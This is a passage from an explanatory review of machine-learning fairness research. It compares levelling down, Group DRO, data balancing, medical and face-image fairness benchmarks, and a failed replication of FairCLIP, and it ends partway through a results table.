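The team called this a zero-sum pattern and contrasted it with earlier findings of levelling down in image and language models. The gains and losses were nearly equal for reweighting, which lowered the advantaged group's average true positive rate from 70.4 to 64.6 percent and raised the disadvantaged group's from 60.5 to 66.1 percent. But Fair-SMOTE, which adds artificial training examples, raised the disadvantaged group's rate by 8.1 points and lowered the advantaged group's by only 3.5.

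Whether a higher false positive rate is a gain depends on the decision. The team counted it as a benefit because more people receive the favourable outcome, but a borrower who gets a loan and defaults may be worse off than one who was refused.

Levelling down, or something close to it, still occurred in some tasks. With equalized odds postprocessing, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell significantly in 19 of 32 tasks, while the disadvantaged group's rose significantly in only 14, so in at least five tasks the advantaged group lost and the disadvantaged group had no significant gain. The same subtraction gives at least two such tasks for reweighting and one for adversarial debiasing. These are minimums because the published counts do not show which gains and losses occurred in the same task. Some disadvantaged groups may have had gains too small for the test to detect.

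The other 12 tasks combined two attributes, such as sex and race, and so had four groups. Across the 84 combinations of these tasks with seven methods, the most advantaged group's positive-decision rate fell significantly in 49 percent, and the least advantaged group's rose in 68 percent. The second most advantaged group's rate rose in 23 combinations and fell in 25.

The team then tried to avoid the losses by applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with ordinary MirrorFair on the 32 single-attribute tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly in 28. The advantaged group received more positive decisions in 19 tasks, but the demographic parity gap was larger in 16. The overall positive-decision rate rose by 3.3 points over the original model, compared with 2.3 points for ordinary MirrorFair, so a lender with a fixed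 budget could not make the extra approvals without refusing other applicants.

The study also included a simple threshold method, which lowered or raised the disadvantaged group's cut-off until both groups had the same positive-decision rate. It left a smaller demographic parity gap than MirrorFair in 19 of 32 tasks and a larger one in 4, but it was less accurate in 24 and more accurate in none. The team dropped it as impractical because of the lost accuracy. But the team set the thresholds for exact parity, while MirrorFair could leave a gap. If the threshold method had been allowed the same gap, it might have matched or beaten MirrorFair.

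## Data balancing against special training for the worst-off group

The comparisons so far mostly judged methods by the gap between groups, which a method can close by levelling down. Researchers who work with images and text more often try to raise accuracy for the worst-off group, which levelling down cannot do. They have proposed special methods of training neural networks for this. The simple baseline is ordinary training on data in which every group is equally common. In a 2021 comparison, this baseline did about as well as the best special method on three datasets and clearly worse on a fourth.

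### A cue that works for most examples

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. In the usual test, a model must predict whether the person is blond. The training data look like this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |

Only 2 percent of the men are blond, compared with 24 percent of the women, so a network can do well on average by treating a male face as a sign of dark hair. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way with standard settings, its accuracy was 94.8 percent overall but 41.1 percent for the worst of the four groups. Their Waterbirds dataset of bird pictures poses the same problem, since only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

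### What the methods do

*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimization, is the method that Sagawa and colleagues were testing on the birds. It tries to minimise the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, where loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Each group has a weight, and training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a training example and compute the model's loss on it.
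2. Multiply the weight of that example's group by exp(*η* × loss), where *η* is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the model on the example, by an amount proportional to its group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses are 2 and 0.1, and *η* is 0.1. After one example from each, the weights are about 55 and 45 percent. The weight of the group with the higher loss keeps growing until its loss comes down.

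Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, though not for the people it later classifies. It also needs a limit on how closely the network fits the training data. A network that fits the data perfectly has almost no loss in any group, so Group DRO has no worst-off group to focus on. With standard settings, it scored 41.1 percent on CelebA, the same as ordinary training, but it reached 88.3 percent when training stopped early.

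In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid labelling the training data by group. They briefly trained an ordinary model, listed the training examples it got wrong, and then trained a second model on data in which each listed example appeared several times. The first model tends to rely on the misleading cue, so its mistakes are often the examples where the cue fails. On CelebA, the list included 94.7 percent of the worst group's training images. Those images made up 9.4 percent of the list, compared with 0.9 percent of all the training data.

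Liu and colleagues also replaced every bird picture on the list of mistakes with a random one from the same group. Worst-group accuracy fell only from 86.7 to 86.0 percent. Which pictures were on the list hardly mattered as long as each group's share of it stayed the same, which suggests that Just Train Twice works largely as a rough form of data balancing.

Researchers can also balance the data directly. *Subsampling* cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which on CelebA leaves 5,548 images, or 3.4 percent of the data. Half the remaining men and half the remaining women are blond, so sex no longer predicts hair colour. *Reweighting* keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often, so each image of a blond man is drawn about 29 times as often as in ordinary training. Both methods have a version that balances only the outcomes, blond and not blond, and needs no group labels.

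Reweighting fixes each group's weight in advance, while Group DRO adjusts it during training. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex (roughly, it has a single valley), some set of fixed weights leads to the same model as Group DRO. Neural networks have no such guarantee, and even where suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as running Group DRO. In the researchers' own tests, Group DRO beat reweighting by 3.4 points on Waterbirds, 5.6 on CelebA and 12.9 on a language task.

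### The 2021 comparison

Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, repeated the comparison with more tuning and added two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments, to CelebA and Waterbirds. In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, a model must spot toxic online comments, and any mention of a demographic group is a misleading sign of toxicity. The base models were ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both standard at the time.

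The team tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for every method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. They chose the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Method | Group labels in training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average |
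|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting outcomes | No | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 76.2 |
| Subsampling outcomes | No | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 69.6 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 78.4 |
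| Subsampling groups | Yes | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 80.5 |

Balancing is competitive with Group DRO but not better on every dataset. Group DRO led on CelebA, and balancing led on Waterbirds and CivilComments. None of those differences was statistically significant, but five runs are too few to rule out a real difference of a point or two. On MultiNLI, Group DRO won by 8.4 points, which gave it the best average.

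Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude a method for MultiNLI. Only 7 percent of its training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the cue is weak and the model has to learn much more than to ignore it. Subsampling leaves only 9,126 of the 206,175 training pairs.

Among the methods that train without group labels, ordinary training came surprisingly close to Just Train Twice, which led by only 0.6 points on average in this comparison. Liu and colleagues had reported an average lead of 16.2 points over the same four datasets. Just Train Twice scored about 3 points lower than in their paper, but ordinary training scored 12 points higher, including a rise from 47.2 to 79.7 percent on CelebA. Both teams had chosen settings by worst-group validation accuracy, so the difference probably comes from which settings they tried. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), which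 took its baselines' settings from earlier papers, again reported a low CelebA score for ordinary training, 46.9 percent, compared with 80.4 percent for reweighting outcomes and 81.3 percent for Just Train Twice.

The 2021 design had its own bias toward simple methods, because 50 tries cover a larger share of their possible settings. On the image datasets, ordinary training had 105 combinations of settings, not counting the stopping point, while Just Train Twice had 1,890. The search could therefore cover nearly half of the first set but less than 3 percent of the second. The tuned settings also left out an adjustment for group size that had raised Group DRO from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds in the original paper. Both special methods might have improved with a longer search, which balancing does not need.

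Subsampling was also much faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through the training data, compared with 39 for Group DRO and 74 for Just Train Twice. It was less sensitive to settings. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, the average drop was 1.5 points for subsampling groups, 10.3 for Group DRO and 12 for reweighting groups.

### Group labels hidden in the validation data

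Every figure in that table depends on group labels, including those in the rows marked "No", because settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which can't be computed without knowing the groups. Liu and colleagues disclosed this in their abstract. To measure how much it mattered, they retuned Just Train Twice and two other methods that need no group labels in training, choosing settings by average validation accuracy instead. One of the two, *Learning from Failure*, trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to the examples the biased model does poorly on. The other, *CVaR DRO*, concentrates at each step on the examples with the highest loss.

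| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

In the same paper, ordinary training tuned with the labels reached 72.6 percent on Waterbirds and 47.2 percent on CelebA. Without the labels, all three special methods did worse than that.

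Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found the same dependence in every method they tested. When they selected models by average accuracy, Just Train Twice fell by 19.7 points to 54.4 percent, below ordinary training at 57.9 percent. Reweighting outcomes did best among the methods that don't use group labels in training, at 63.1 percent.

A small number of group labels in the validation set recovers most of the worst-group accuracy lost by tuning without them. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* retuned Just Train Twice with different shares of the validation labels. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 42.1 percent with no labels, 68.3 percent with 2 percent of the labels and 80.5 percent with 5 percent. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues reached 86.9 percent with only 119 labelled validation images, but 76.0 percent with half as many. These methods therefore need few labels, but someone still has to know in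 advance which groups to label.

Small validation sets are also a problem when they contain the same misleading cue as the training data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this situation because it is common in medicine. Their validation sets had too few examples from the minority groups to choose settings reliably.

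Some recent papers state how methods use group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies Just Train Twice as "validation-group-supervised", and the results table in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows whether each method used group labels for training or only for tuning. Where no group labels exist, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses accuracy on the worst outcome class instead.

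### Newer methods and newer models

Several later methods train a network normally and then refit only its last layer on held-out data. The best known, *Deep Feature Reweighting*, uses a held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Others use unbalanced data and still report gains, which led some researchers to suspect that refitting helps even without balanced groups.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the balance of the training and held-out sets separately, from 5 minority examples per 100 majority examples to equal numbers. Refitting gave a significant gain only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Worst-group accuracy after refitting closely followed that of ordinary training on equally balanced data on Waterbirds (average correlation 0.93) and CivilComments (above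 0.99), but less closely on CelebA (about 0.75) and MultiNLI (about 0.80). The image results were similar with a small vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet-50.

In the same experiments, the results depended on how Hill and colleagues balanced the groups. When they reweighted groups on CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy dropped sharply as training went on, but it stayed stable when they subsampled. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal group sizes are not always best.

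Groups may not need to be equal in size. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculated the accuracy of an idealised classifier for 117,649 mixes of four groups. Equal groups gave an average accuracy across groups of 92.1 percent, and a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8 percent. A team collecting data could therefore stop well short of equal numbers and lose very little accuracy.

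Newer training methods do report higher figures. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) adds two penalties to training and reaches about 91 percent accuracy on CelebA's worst group with either one. With neither, accuracy is 89.0 percent, already above the 85.6 percent for subsampling in 2021, so the penalties account for only about two points of the improvement.

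Delzer and Bender compared Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting with methods that use explanations of a model's decisions to correct it. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent of them. It adds altered copies of training examples to break the link between cue and outcome. Like data balancing, it changes the data, but it creates the missing examples instead of discarding common ones.

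Other comparisons leave out data balancing. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a variant of Group DRO that raised worst-group accuracy on an income task from 56 to 61 percent, with standard deviations of 4 and 6 points. Ordinary training reached 8 percent, and the results table has no row for balanced data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* takes many baseline figures from earlier papers, including Group DRO's 91.4 percent on Waterbirds and 88.9 percent on CelebA, which date from 2019. Waterbirds is also a questionable test because some of its birds are mislabeled, and Tan and colleagues warn about the dataset in their 2026 image benchmark.

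There is less evidence on stronger pretrained models. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3 than with the older BERT, and attributes this mainly to improvements in the pretrained model. Group DRO's 8.4-point advantage over balancing on MultiNLI was measured with BERT, so it may not hold for a newer model.

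Both approaches also depend on choosing the right groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) divided each dataset, including CelebA and CivilComments, into groups in several ways. With both Group DRO and resampling, some groupings raised worst-group accuracy and others lowered it below that of a model with no intervention.

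## Medical and face images: tuned ordinary training as the rival

Two large benchmarks, one on medical images in 2022 and one mostly on faces in 2026, compared fairness interventions for image models with carefully tuned ordinary training. Neither found an intervention designed for fairness that reliably did better. The methods that did best were general techniques for making a network more accurate on new images, which don't use group labels. An earlier study of face images helps explain these results.

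### When both groups lose

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested existing interventions on the CelebA photographs, with men and women as the groups. They averaged the results over 13 attributes, such as smiling or wearing glasses. The table shows four of the methods, each compared with ordinary training on the same type of network.

| Method | Gap in true positive rates | True positive rate, better-off group | True positive rate, worse-off group | Accuracy, worse-off group |
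|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap | 12.5 → 3.8 | 73.9 → 56.1 | 61.3 → 52.3 | 90.1 → 87.9 |
| FairMixup, which blends images from the two groups | 8.0 → 3.6 | 80.9 → 47.9 | 72.9 → 44.3 | 91.4 → 86.4 |
| Reweighting | 15.2 → 7.7 | 72.3 → 67.4 | 57.1 → 59.7 | 89.5 → 89.1 |
| A separate final classifier per group | 15.2 → 9.6 | 72.3 → 75.6 | 57.1 → 66.1 | 89.5 → 88.9 |

The first two methods closed much of the gap by making the model miss more true cases in both groups. This is worse than ordinary levelling down, which harms only the better-off group.

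Zietlow and colleagues concluded that existing methods generally harm everyone. Their accuracy figures support this for the worse-off group, which lost accuracy under every existing method they tested. But reweighting raised that group's true positive rate, and separate classifiers raised it for both groups, though with more false positives. That could be a good trade-off in medical screening, where a missed case may be worse than a false alarm.

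Their explanation starts by splitting each group's error into three parts. Noise (*N*) comes from inconsistent labels, bias (*B*) from the model's inability to fit the data, and variance (*V*) from having learned from one particular set of examples. The expected gap between groups *a* and *b* is then

|(*N*ₐ + *B*ₐ + *V*ₐ) − (*N*ᵦ + *B*ᵦ + *V*ᵦ)|

A large network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which makes the first two parts nearly zero and leaves a gap of about |*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ|. This difference appears only on new images, so a penalty computed on the training images has almost nothing to correct. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the penalty may work mainly by adding noise to training. The argument does not apply to demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier can violate.

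More generally, Mittelstadt and colleagues say levelling down happens because it is often the most accurate way to make groups equal. They expect exceptions when model selection fails or when the model is too simple to treat the groups differently.

If the gap comes from variance, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues generated artificial faces and added more of them for whichever group the model was doing worst on. This raised the worse-off group's accuracy only from 90.1 to 90.4 percent and widened the gap in true positive rates from 12.5 to 14.3 points. For each model, they also reported the best score it reached on the evaluation images at any point in training, so small differences may be luck.

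RandAugment is an existing technique that randomly distorts the training images, for example by rotating or shifting them. In a separate test, it raised the worse-off group's accuracy from 89.2 to 90.2 percent, more than the artificial faces alone, which raised it to 89.6 percent.

The artificial faces helped much more when Zietlow and colleagues grouped people by both sex and the attribute to be predicted. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7 to 68.1 percent and the gap in true positive rates fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Without the focus on the worst group, artificial faces raised that group's accuracy by only 0.1 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from changing how often each group appeared in training, much as data balancing does.

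### Ten medical datasets

In *MEDFAIR*, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) trained over 7,000 models on ten public datasets, ranging from a few hundred scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. They divided patients by age, sex, race or skin type and compared eleven methods, including ordinary training, resampling, Group DRO and several methods that try to remove information about a patient's group from the network's internal representation.

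Their main measure was AUC, the probability that the model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Random guessing gives 50 percent. For each dataset and attribute, they tried 20 combinations of settings per method. This favoured ordinary training because it had only a learning rate to tune, while one competing method had five settings.

Before comparing methods, Zong and colleagues tested three rules for choosing the final model on validation data, using ordinary training throughout:

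- Choose the model with the highest overall AUC.
- Choose the model with the highest worst-group AUC among those on the Pareto frontier of the groups' AUCs.
- Choose the model closest to an imaginary ideal that has the best AUC seen for each group.

Zong and colleagues tested 18 combinations of dataset and attribute. Switching from the first rule to the second raised worst-group AUC in 14 of the 18, and the average gain across all 18 was about one point. Overall AUC fell by less than a point. A paper that used the second rule for its intervention and the first for its baseline could therefore report a one-point gain in worst-group AUC from an intervention that did nothing. Of the 17 earlier papers they reviewed, five did not state their rule and one reported the best test result for each measure.

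The largest changes came from small datasets. On the two collections of chest X-rays, the second rule raised worst-group AUC in all six combinations, by at most 0.6 points. It raised worst-group AUC by 8 points on lung scans divided by age, where the test set had only about 60 scans, and lowered it by 7 points on a similarly small set of eye scans.

### What a non-significant difference means

For the comparison of methods, Zong and colleagues used the second rule throughout. They ranked the eleven methods in each combination of dataset and attribute, then averaged each method's ranks. A Friedman test checks whether the averages differ by more than random rankings would. If they do, a Nemenyi test gives the smallest difference that counts as significant for any two methods:

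critical difference = *q* √(*k*(*k* + 1) / (6*N*))

where *k* is the number of methods, *N* is the number of rankings, and *q* depends on *k* and the significance level. With eleven methods, 18 rankings and a 5 percent level, *q* is 3.22 and the critical difference is 3.6 places.

No method was significantly better than ordinary training in overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap between groups. The same was true when Zong and colleagues tested the models on images from a different source.

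This does not show that the methods are equally good. The test corrects for comparing 55 pairs of methods, so it can miss a real difference between two of them. It also ignores the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 8. With few datasets, it can miss even a consistent difference. When 13 methods are compared on seven datasets, the critical difference is 6.9 places, so a method that came fourth on every dataset would not be significantly better than one that came tenth on every dataset.

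One method in the medical comparison, SWAD, is probably better than ordinary training. It averages the network's weights over many training steps to find a solution that small changes in the weights would hardly affect. SWAD ranked first for both overall and worst-group AUC. On the chest X-rays, which have by far the largest test sets, its worst-group AUC was 0.6 to 6.2 points higher than ordinary training's in all six combinations. These combinations reuse the same two sets of images, so they are not independent confirmations.

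SWAD comes from research on making models work on unfamiliar data, and it does not use group labels. Its success fits Zietlow and colleagues' argument that gaps in large networks arise mainly on new images.

### A longer search on seven datasets

Tan and colleagues tuned each method more extensively in their 2026 benchmark, NH-Fair, trying 100 to 200 combinations of settings per method on each dataset. This took over 10,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. They compared ordinary training with 13 other methods, all on a small pretrained network, and averaged the final results over five runs.

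Their strongest alternative was RandAugment without the colour changes, which could have hidden differences in skin tone. The table compares it with ordinary training. The figures are accuracy in percent, except for AUC on the two skin-lesion datasets, HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Worst group: ordinary → augmented | Gap: ordinary → augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
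| CelebA | Wavy hair | Gender | 83.76 → 83.89 | 6.76 → 6.80 |
| UTKFace | Gender | White or not | 91.78 → 92.19 | 2.26 → 2.34 |
| FairFace | Ethnicity, seven classes | Gender | 66.34 → 67.69 | 0.87 → 1.44 |
| Facet | Whether a face is visible | Gender | 64.25 → 64.94 | 4.31 → 3.78 |
| HAM10000 | Malignant lesion | Age | 84.67 → 84.67 | 4.11 → 4.99 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Malignant lesion | Skin type | 88.39 → 90.15 | 2.92 → 2.51 |
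| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 84.20 → 84.52 | 2.87 → 3.14 |

Tan and colleagues concluded that augmentation consistently made models fairer without making them less accurate. Overall accuracy or AUC rose on all seven datasets, and worst-group performance rose on six and stayed the same on the other. But the gap between groups grew on five, so whether augmentation made the models fairer depends on the measure.

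Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. The worst-group gains on FairFace and Fitzpatrick17k are probably real, but none of the changes in the gap is clearly larger than chance could produce.

Augmentation is also best seen as a stronger form of ordinary training. The basic version only flipped images at random, and the other interventions did not get the extra distortions. In a small follow-up on UTKFace, Tan and colleagues combined augmentation with Group DRO. The combination had almost the same worst-group accuracy as augmentation alone, 92.2 percent. Its gap was smaller, 1.6 points instead of 2.3, because accuracy was lower in the better-off group. On HAM10000, the combination had a lower worst-group AUC than augmentation alone.

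### From validation to test

Tan and colleagues sorted each method's chosen model into one of four zones by comparing it with ordinary training:

- *Optimal*: both groups do better.
- *Sub-optimal*: the worse-off group gains and the better-off group loses.
- *Degradation*: both groups do worse.
- *Unwanted*: the better-off group gains and the worse-off group loses.

If no model was optimal or sub-optimal, they chose the least damaging one in the degradation zone, and never one from the unwanted zone. "Optimal" does not require a smaller gap, so augmentation could count as optimal on FairFace even though the gap grew by two thirds.

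They made these choices on validation data and then checked the zones on test data.

| Method | Datasets where optimal in validation | Datasets where optimal in test |
|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 7 | 7 |
| Last-layer retraining (Deep Feature Reweighting) | 7 | 2 |
| Fair contrastive learning | 6 | 4 |
| Resampling | 3 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 2 | 1 |

Last-layer retraining fell furthest, probably because it refitted the last layer on the validation images, so its validation results partly measured its fit to data it had been trained on. Its settings include an option to add training data, which suggests that it otherwise used only held-out images. On FairFace, its test accuracy was 63.2 percent, compared with 66.8 percent for ordinary training.

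For the 12 methods that ran on all seven datasets, the validation and test zones matched in only 46 of 84 cases. The chosen model's validation results are partly due to luck, and a small difference can easily change sign on new data.

Fair contrastive learning was the best of the methods designed for fairness. It trains the network to represent images of the same class similarly, regardless of group. On UTKFace, it had the highest accuracy of any method, with 93.5 percent overall and 92.6 percent for the worst-performing group.

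Methods that penalise disparities directly could greatly reduce them, but lost accuracy. One such method, MCDP, raised the demographic parity score on CelebA from 67 to 93, where 100 means equal rates of positive predictions. Accuracy fell from 86.6 to 80.3 percent, and worst-group accuracy from 83.8 to 77.1 percent. A milder penalty, GapReg, raised the equalized odds score from 82 to 94 and lowered overall accuracy by only about one point. A user who values equal error rates might reasonably accept that loss.

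### Two selection rules in one comparison

In the main results, Tan and colleagues favoured accuracy in both groups when selecting models from ordinary training, but a small gap between the groups when selecting models from interventions. If an intervention had several optimal models, they could pass over one that was more accurate for both groups and choose one with a smaller gap. This could make interventions look less accurate than they are.

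Tan and colleagues also reported results for three methods using a single selection rule, the highest overall accuracy or AUC. The table shows how often the two alternatives beat ordinary training under each approach.

| Selection | Augmentation: better worst group | Augmentation: smaller gap | Group DRO: better worst group | Group DRO: smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different rules, as in the main results | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
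| Same rule for all | 7 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

With the same rule, augmentation improved the worst group by about one point on average, more than the 0.7 points in the main results. Group DRO went from worse than ordinary training on most datasets to roughly equal, so part of its poor showing came from the choice of model. Tan and colleagues did not publish the same check for the other 11 alternatives.

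### How well tuned the baseline was

Tan and colleagues also tested which choices matter most in ordinary training. They compared four optimizers (the procedures that update a network's weights), six batch sizes and four network sizes. The optimizer caused the largest variation in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure. They recommend tuning the optimizer and its learning rate together before anything else.

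Starting from a pretrained network usually raised accuracy, especially on small datasets, and did not harm the worse-off group. Neither pretraining nor using larger networks consistently narrowed the gap between groups.

These results raise a problem for the main comparison, which included only SGD and Adam. With the other two optimizers, AdamW and Adagrad, ordinary training reached a worst-group AUC of about 90.4 percent on Fitzpatrick17k, up from 88.4. Only one of the 13 alternatives did better in the main results. On Waterbirds, Adagrad raised ordinary training's worst-group accuracy from 84.2 to 87.1 percent, which only two alternatives exceeded.

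The alternatives had looked strongest on those two datasets. In the main results, 12 of the 13 beat ordinary training for the worst group on Fitzpatrick17k and 10 did on Waterbirds, but no more than four did on any other dataset. Some of the apparent gains may therefore have come from a poor choice of optimizer for the baseline. Tan and colleagues did not test the alternatives with AdamW or Adagrad, which might have improved them too.

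Tan and colleagues warn that Waterbirds makes methods look stronger than demographic datasets do, because a misleading background may be easier to correct than a gap between groups of people. The worst-group results support this only partly, since more methods improved them on Fitzpatrick17k, where the groups are skin types, than on Waterbirds. The equalized odds results support it more strongly. On Waterbirds, resampling raised the score from 67 to 91, and last-layer retraining raised it to 98. On Fitzpatrick17k, ordinary training already scored 95, and neither method changed that by even a point.

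Tan and colleagues also measured accuracy by background alone, while earlier Waterbirds studies measured it for each combination of background and bird type. A model can be equally accurate on both backgrounds while making opposite mistakes on them. The search let resampling use either definition of the groups but listed no such choice for Group DRO. If Group DRO used only the backgrounds, that would explain why its equalized odds score was 67, the same as for ordinary training.

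### Models that answer questions about pictures

Tan and colleagues also tested 12 open vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. The models answered without any training on the datasets. They were released in 2024 and 2025 and are now well behind the best available.

They did well on some tasks. On UTKFace, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was 97.3 percent accurate with a gap of 0.9 points, compared with 92.8 percent and 2.3 points for ordinary training. On CelebA, the most accurate of the 12, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, was 83.7 percent accurate, compared with 86.6 percent for ordinary training, and its gap was larger. The comparison is uneven because the small trained network could learn how CelebA's annotators used the label "wavy hair", while the larger models may have seen some of the test images during pretraining.

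Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Averaged over five datasets, the gap grew from 3.9 points in the smallest LLaVA model to 7.3 in the largest, but it shrank from 10.5 to 3.2 points in the Gemma family.

The question's wording could matter more than the model's size. Tan and colleagues asked the 12-billion-parameter Gemma the wavy-hair question in three ways. The gap was 1.8 points with the first wording, 3.9 with the second and 23.6 with the third, which was also the most accurate overall. They describe the results as broadly consistent across wordings, with a few extreme cases, but a benchmark that used only one wording could have ranked this model among the fairest or the least fair.

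They also tested two methods for reducing bias in CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with captions. On CelebA, FairerCLIP reduced CLIP's gap from 16.0 points to 15.6, and SFID reduced it to 13.7. Neither raised worst-group accuracy, which was 67.4 percent without correction, 67.3 percent with FairerCLIP, and 66.4 percent with SFID.

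## Pretrained models: a failed replication and plain prompts as rivals

CLIP, the picture-and-caption model on which Tan and colleagues tested two corrections, is *pretrained*, meaning that its developer trained it once on a large general dataset and other people adapt it to their own tasks. One method for making CLIP fairer failed when a second team repeated the experiment. For language models, the simple baseline is a written instruction, which beat further training in one comparison but did poorly in two other studies.

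### A penalty on similarity scores

*FairCLIP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 10,000 eye patients, each with an image of the back of the eye, a clinical note and a diagnosis of glaucoma or no glaucoma. CLIP turns an image and a text into lists of numbers and computes a similarity score from them. Ordinary fine-tuning continues CLIP's training on these records, so that each image scores higher with its own patient's note than with other patients' notes. The researchers then diagnose a patient by checking whether the image scores higher with the caption "A photo of glaucoma" or "A photo of non-glaucoma". This is called zero-shot classification, because nobody has trained the model on labelled diagnoses.

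FairCLIP adds a penalty to the fine-tuning. For each small batch of patients, it takes the similarity between each image and its own note, then compares the distribution of these scores in each group with the distribution in the whole batch:

loss = CLIP loss + *λ* Σₐ *d*(whole batch, group *a*)

Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty and *d* is the Sinkhorn distance. This is roughly the least total movement of scores needed to turn one distribution into the other, with an extra term that makes it easier to compute. If Black patients' images matched their notes less closely than other patients' did, the penalty would push the two distributions together. The penalty does not use the diagnoses.

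In *FairCLIP* (2024), Luo and colleagues reported a significant improvement in both fairness and performance, but their results were mixed. With the smaller of two versions of CLIP, the gap in positive-decision rates between racial groups fell from 15.4 to 6.1 points, and AUC rose from 67.8 to 70.2 percent. With the larger version, AUC also rose, but the gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds were wider than with plain fine-tuning for all four attributes (race, gender, ethnicity and preferred language). Each figure was an average of three runs, and some gaps had standard deviations of about 10 points. The baseline did receive proper attention, since the supplement states that the training settings came from extensive tuning of plain CLIP.

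### What the second team found

Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, found three differences between the released code and the published method. The code summed the squares of an image's similarities to every note in the batch, instead of using its similarity to its own note, so a patient's score depended on which other patients were in the batch. It also divided each group's scores by their sum before computing the distance. Finally, it selected the final model using the test set, the same fault that Schelter and colleagues found in the first large comparison.

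Bakker and colleagues ran the released code but moved model selection to the validation data. They also wrote a version that followed the published description. The table shows their results for the smaller CLIP model, with AUC in percent and equalized odds gaps in points.

| Attribute | AUC: plain fine-tuning | AUC: released code | AUC: second version | Gap: plain fine-tuning | Gap: released code | Gap: second version |
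|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 70.1 | 66.3 | 59.5 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.8 |
| Gender | 70.1 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| Ethnicity | 70.1 | 65.3 | 62.2 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 8.6 |
| Language | 70.1 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 14.4 |

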